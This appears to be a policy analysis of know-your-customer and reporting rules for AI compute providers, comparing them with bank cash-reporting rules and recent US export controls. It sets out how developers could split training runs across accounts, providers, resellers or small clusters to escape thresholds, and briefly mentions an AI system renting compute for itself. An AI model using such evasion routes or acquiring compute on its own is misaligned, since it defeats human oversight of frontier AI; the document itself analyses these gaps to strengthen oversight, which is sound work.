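US banks must report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in one day. Under Treasury regulations, a bank must treat several deposits as one if it knows they are by or for the same person. If someone pays in $6,000 at one branch in the morning and another $6,000 at another branch in the afternoon, the bank has to report $12,000, provided it recognises the customer. If the second deposit comes a day later, the cash rule doesn't apply, but the bank may have to file a suspicious-activity report. Splitting deposits to avoid the cash report is a crime, even if the money was earned legally.

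*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. Banks use "know your customer" to mean verifying a client's identity. This includes identifying the beneficial owners, the people who control a company or own at least 25% of it, even if the account is in another name.

The bank rule and the compute rule both have a threshold and rely on an intermediary that already keeps records for its own business. In both, the account holder may be acting for someone else. Compute providers have some advantages over banks. A bank has a great many customers to watch, but only a few compute customers rent thousands of chips, usually under contracts that take time to negotiate. A provider can also add up a customer's compute for years, while a bank's cash total starts again every day.

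A customer who uses several institutions is easier to track in banking than in compute, because banks all report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency that can compare their reports. No equivalent register exists for compute. The AI laws described earlier also seem not to make splitting itself an offence, so an investigator would have to show that the developer breached some other duty.

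The banking record offers more evidence about compliance than about catching evaders. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few institutions complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and customers tried harder to avoid it. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but FinCEN still had trouble with criminals who hid behind shell companies. This evidence supports the case for serious penalties, but it doesn't show what share of split deposits banks detect.

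### One account

With a single account, the provider only has to keep a running total. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can complete a full identity check before the customer crosses it. The customer would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors and owners, a general description of the work and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom it sublets the chips. (Egan and Heim add that such checks could stop an AI system from renting computing power for itself.)

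They expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it, in which case the warnings would rarely trouble anyone else. Splitting a run undermines this expectation, but each piece would still be expensive. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) estimate that renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $350 million or more. The run would take 48,000 H100s for 60 days. If it were divided into forty equal jobs, each would use 1,200 chips and cost nearly $9 million. In 2023 anyone who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so a salesperson would probably have dealt with every piece.

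A high total still doesn't prove that the customer trained a model above the threshold. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as training the final version, because developers run experiments along the way. A customer billed for 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Several accounts at one provider

Suppose four companies each use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same provider. Each is at 30% of a 10²⁶ threshold, so none triggers a warning. If one developer owns all four, its total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The provider can discover this only if it has already asked who owns each company, and it would not have asked under a scheme that reserves the full check for accounts near the threshold.

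Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for noticing when one entity poses as several customers. They think many providers already look for this, to stop customers from getting around their terms of service. They also suggest a lighter identity check for all cloud customers and a full check for only the largest. The lighter check would help with the four companies only if it covered their owners.

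Ownership data can be hard to verify. Egan and Heim expected a new US register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, to make this easier. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it, so a provider can't rely on the register to check most American customers.

Ownership can also link companies that work independently. An investor with 25% of each of two rival AI laboratories is a beneficial owner of both, though neither helps train the other's model. A provider that automatically added up their compute would raise a false alarm, so it is better to treat a shared owner as a reason to look for shared staff, payments or checkpoints.

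### Several providers

When a developer uses several providers, linking its jobs requires comparing the providers' records. Heim and Egan propose that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold, using a technique called private set intersection. Each provider encodes its customer list so that two providers can find the names on both lists without reading the rest of each other's.

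This would work for the earlier run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the developer divided it equally among four providers. Each provider would see 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 50% warning level, and the match would reveal the other accounts. With ten providers, each would see only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and have no reason to list the customer. To catch this, the providers would need a much lower level for sharing than for warnings. They would also have to compare owners as well as account names, because a developer could use a different company at each provider.

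Competition law is another obstacle, because the providers are rivals and a customer's use of compute is commercially sensitive. Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have accepted companies sharing information about cyber threats, and recommend official guidance or legislation for compute. Alternatively, each provider could report its customers' totals only to a government agency. The agency could add up each customer's totals across providers, however small the pieces, but it would then hold a confidential record of the whole industry's computing.

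For use below the threshold, Heim and Egan themselves propose much less intrusive reporting. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much compute customers in each region had contracted. A sudden rise in demand from one country might suggest that its developers were splitting runs, or that they were sending small jobs abroad to free their domestic chips for training. The regional totals could not identify the customers behind a particular run.

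Linking jobs to one customer is easier when there are few providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can train frontier models, which is borderline at best. Egan and Heim named five leading providers in 2023: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and NVIDIA. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, now belongs on the list, and Alibaba and Tencent probably do too, for a rough total of eight. Heim and colleagues would also count developers' own data centres, and adding Meta, xAI and ByteDance brings the total to eleven.

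It also concerns companies that can host a whole run, but a split run can use companies with room for only one piece. Each of the forty parallel jobs in the earlier example needs 2,500 H100s. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report about an Indonesian data centre with about 2,300 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips. Each has more than twice the peak speed of an H100, so together they could have handled two of the forty jobs. A sharing scheme limited to the largest cloud companies would leave out operators of this size.

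### Resellers and related companies

A reseller rents or buys chips and lets other people use them, so the supplier may know only the reseller, however carefully it checks its customer. In the Indonesian case, the actual user was reportedly INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that could not have bought the chips under US export rules. The operator paid about $100 million for the chips, and bought them only after it had found the Chinese customer.

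The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule in January 2024. It would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and required the providers to report customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order President Trump issued in 2021, and the reporting requirement came from a separate order that he revoked a year after the proposal. The department had not finalised the rule by then, and no final version seems to have followed.

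Rules on remote access to chips have gone further. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced an interim final rule in November 2026 to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using chips in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

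According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, and to access through an intermediary.

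The unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, this gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Twelve million units therefore equal about 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly 11 years for 10²⁶. INF Tech's reported chips come to about 83 million units, seven times the limit, so the same arrangement would now need a licence.

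If a data centre that acts as a reseller refuses to say who its customers are, the law will presume that its supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company. The Vanguard USA reports that operators already giving restricted companies this much access must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's start or face export restrictions. BIS will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

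This is the closest US law now comes to adding up one customer's chips across sites. But the rule adds data centres together only if they are linked, for instance by shared workloads. On a plain reading, a training run spread across several sites might link them, though an operator that sees only its own part of the run may not know about the other sites. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it doesn't help find an American developer that has split a run among several American providers.

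The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote use of chips, including rentals. For nearly twenty years, BIS has not treated cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). This is presumably why the new rule controls shipments of chips. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported in mid-November that the Senate had not passed it.

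A different bill, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, may restrict remote access first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach this bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

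Enforcement against intermediaries can be slow even when the authorities suspect them. Lau and colleagues describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted entities until November 2026.

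### Chips the developer owns

A developer that uses its own chips has no provider to check its identity or send it a bill. Laws could still require it to register its hardware. The limits in existing rules and proposals vary enormously:

| Rule or proposal | Approximate limit in H100s | What it counts | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former US executive order | 101,000 | One cluster in one data centre | 1 month |
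| BIS rule of November 2026 | 750 | Chips available to one restricted company at linked sites | 11 years |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 16 | One cluster | 500 years |

The times assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The treaty proposal Rahman describes would also ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP. An owner could evade registration by building many clusters of 16 chips, and Rahman simulated how well that would work over ordinary internet connections.

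To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two years, the simulated developer needed 4,706 sites with $3.8 billion of hardware. That is about 75,000 H100s, whereas a single cluster using FP8 at 44% utilisation would need about 1,800 to do the same work in that time. Reaching 10²⁵ took only 34 sites and $31 million. A very low registration limit would therefore make it extremely wasteful to hide a run above the American thresholds, but hiding one at the EU's threshold would remain affordable for a fairly small company. These results extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and Rahman regards the exact figures above 10²⁶ as especially uncertain.

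A limit on speed alone also favours chips with a lot of memory, because they can hold a larger model at each site. Rahman would therefore also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In his simulation, adding this threshold meant that training a model of the same quality took about five times as many sites, and it raised the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP by roughly half.

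Registration relies on owners to declare their clusters. A chip registry would instead record each chip's whereabouts from sale to disposal, so that large numbers of missing chips would attract attention wherever their owner had put them. Chips could also help prove their location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Many chips already in use can't do this, and Rahman warns that a developer could combine them with newer, registered ones.

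Parts of such a system are beginning to appear. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Lau and colleagues report that NVIDIA has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Neither measure shows what the chips are computing.

Some methods don't depend on chips or job records at all. Rahman rates them partly by how well they would work against private developers and states:

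| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. Whistleblowers could help because splitting a run over hundreds of sites takes many people to buy, install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, but not secret training runs. A foreign state's employees would be much harder to reach.

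Financial records also become more useful as a hidden run grows. In Rahman's simulation, splitting a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's across unregistered sites required about $441 million of hardware. Auditors could look for purchases on that scale by companies that had declared no large cluster. Rahman draws on a 2025 report about verifying international AI agreements, in which Baker and colleagues describe six independent layers of verification, including whistleblowers and conventional intelligence. If one layer fails, the others can still work, which matters most when the suspected developer controls its own machines.

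### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and jurisdiction

A full customer check collects the home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers of a company's owners. Egan and Heim answer the privacy objection by arguing that companies already give such information to their banks, and that the provider doesn't need to read any code or data. Their answer works fairly well for checks on who the customer is, but less well for checks on what the chips are for. What a customer says it uses its chips for is hard to verify, and stronger verification would require more of the intrusion that the scheme tries to avoid.

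Trade secrets are at risk even if nobody reads the customer's code, because a rival could infer from a large order that a new model is coming. Heim and Egan therefore want information to flow from industry to government but not back, and want private matching where providers need to compare customers. This approach is reasonable as long as the government can keep the records secure.

Heim and Egan contrast the cost of regulating compute with that of banking rules, which affect every customer. They say a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would affect only a handful of companies, all able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. They also answer the objection that providers already investigate such large customers. Companies tend to do no more than the law requires, they argue, so a common duty would make the checks more consistent. But their cost argument depends on the high threshold. Detecting split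 runs requires ownership data on much smaller customers, and a threshold of 750 or 2,500 chips would cover many ordinary businesses and research institutions.

Jurisdiction is the hardest of these problems. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, customers may move to countries with fewer rules and cloud companies might transfer data centres to foreign owners. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former member of Congress, argues similarly against the chip measures in the defence bill. He recalls that strict export rules for American satellites after 1998 encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. He also cites the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the proposed security mechanisms for chips are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

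The satellite example is stronger evidence against export bans than against identity checks, because identity checks leave most customers free to buy. Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of US cloud services for much the same reason. They also expect many customers to stay where they are for a while because of data-protection laws and because nearby data centres respond faster. That is less reassuring for training than for inference, since a training run has no users waiting for quick answers.

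In the longer term, Egan and Heim want an international body for compute like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for banks and names countries that fail to apply them. Banking also has the Egmont Group, where 166 national financial intelligence units share information. Similar arrangements for compute could let a provider in one country learn that its customer was using chips in another, but only if governments agreed to share records about a technology in which they compete.
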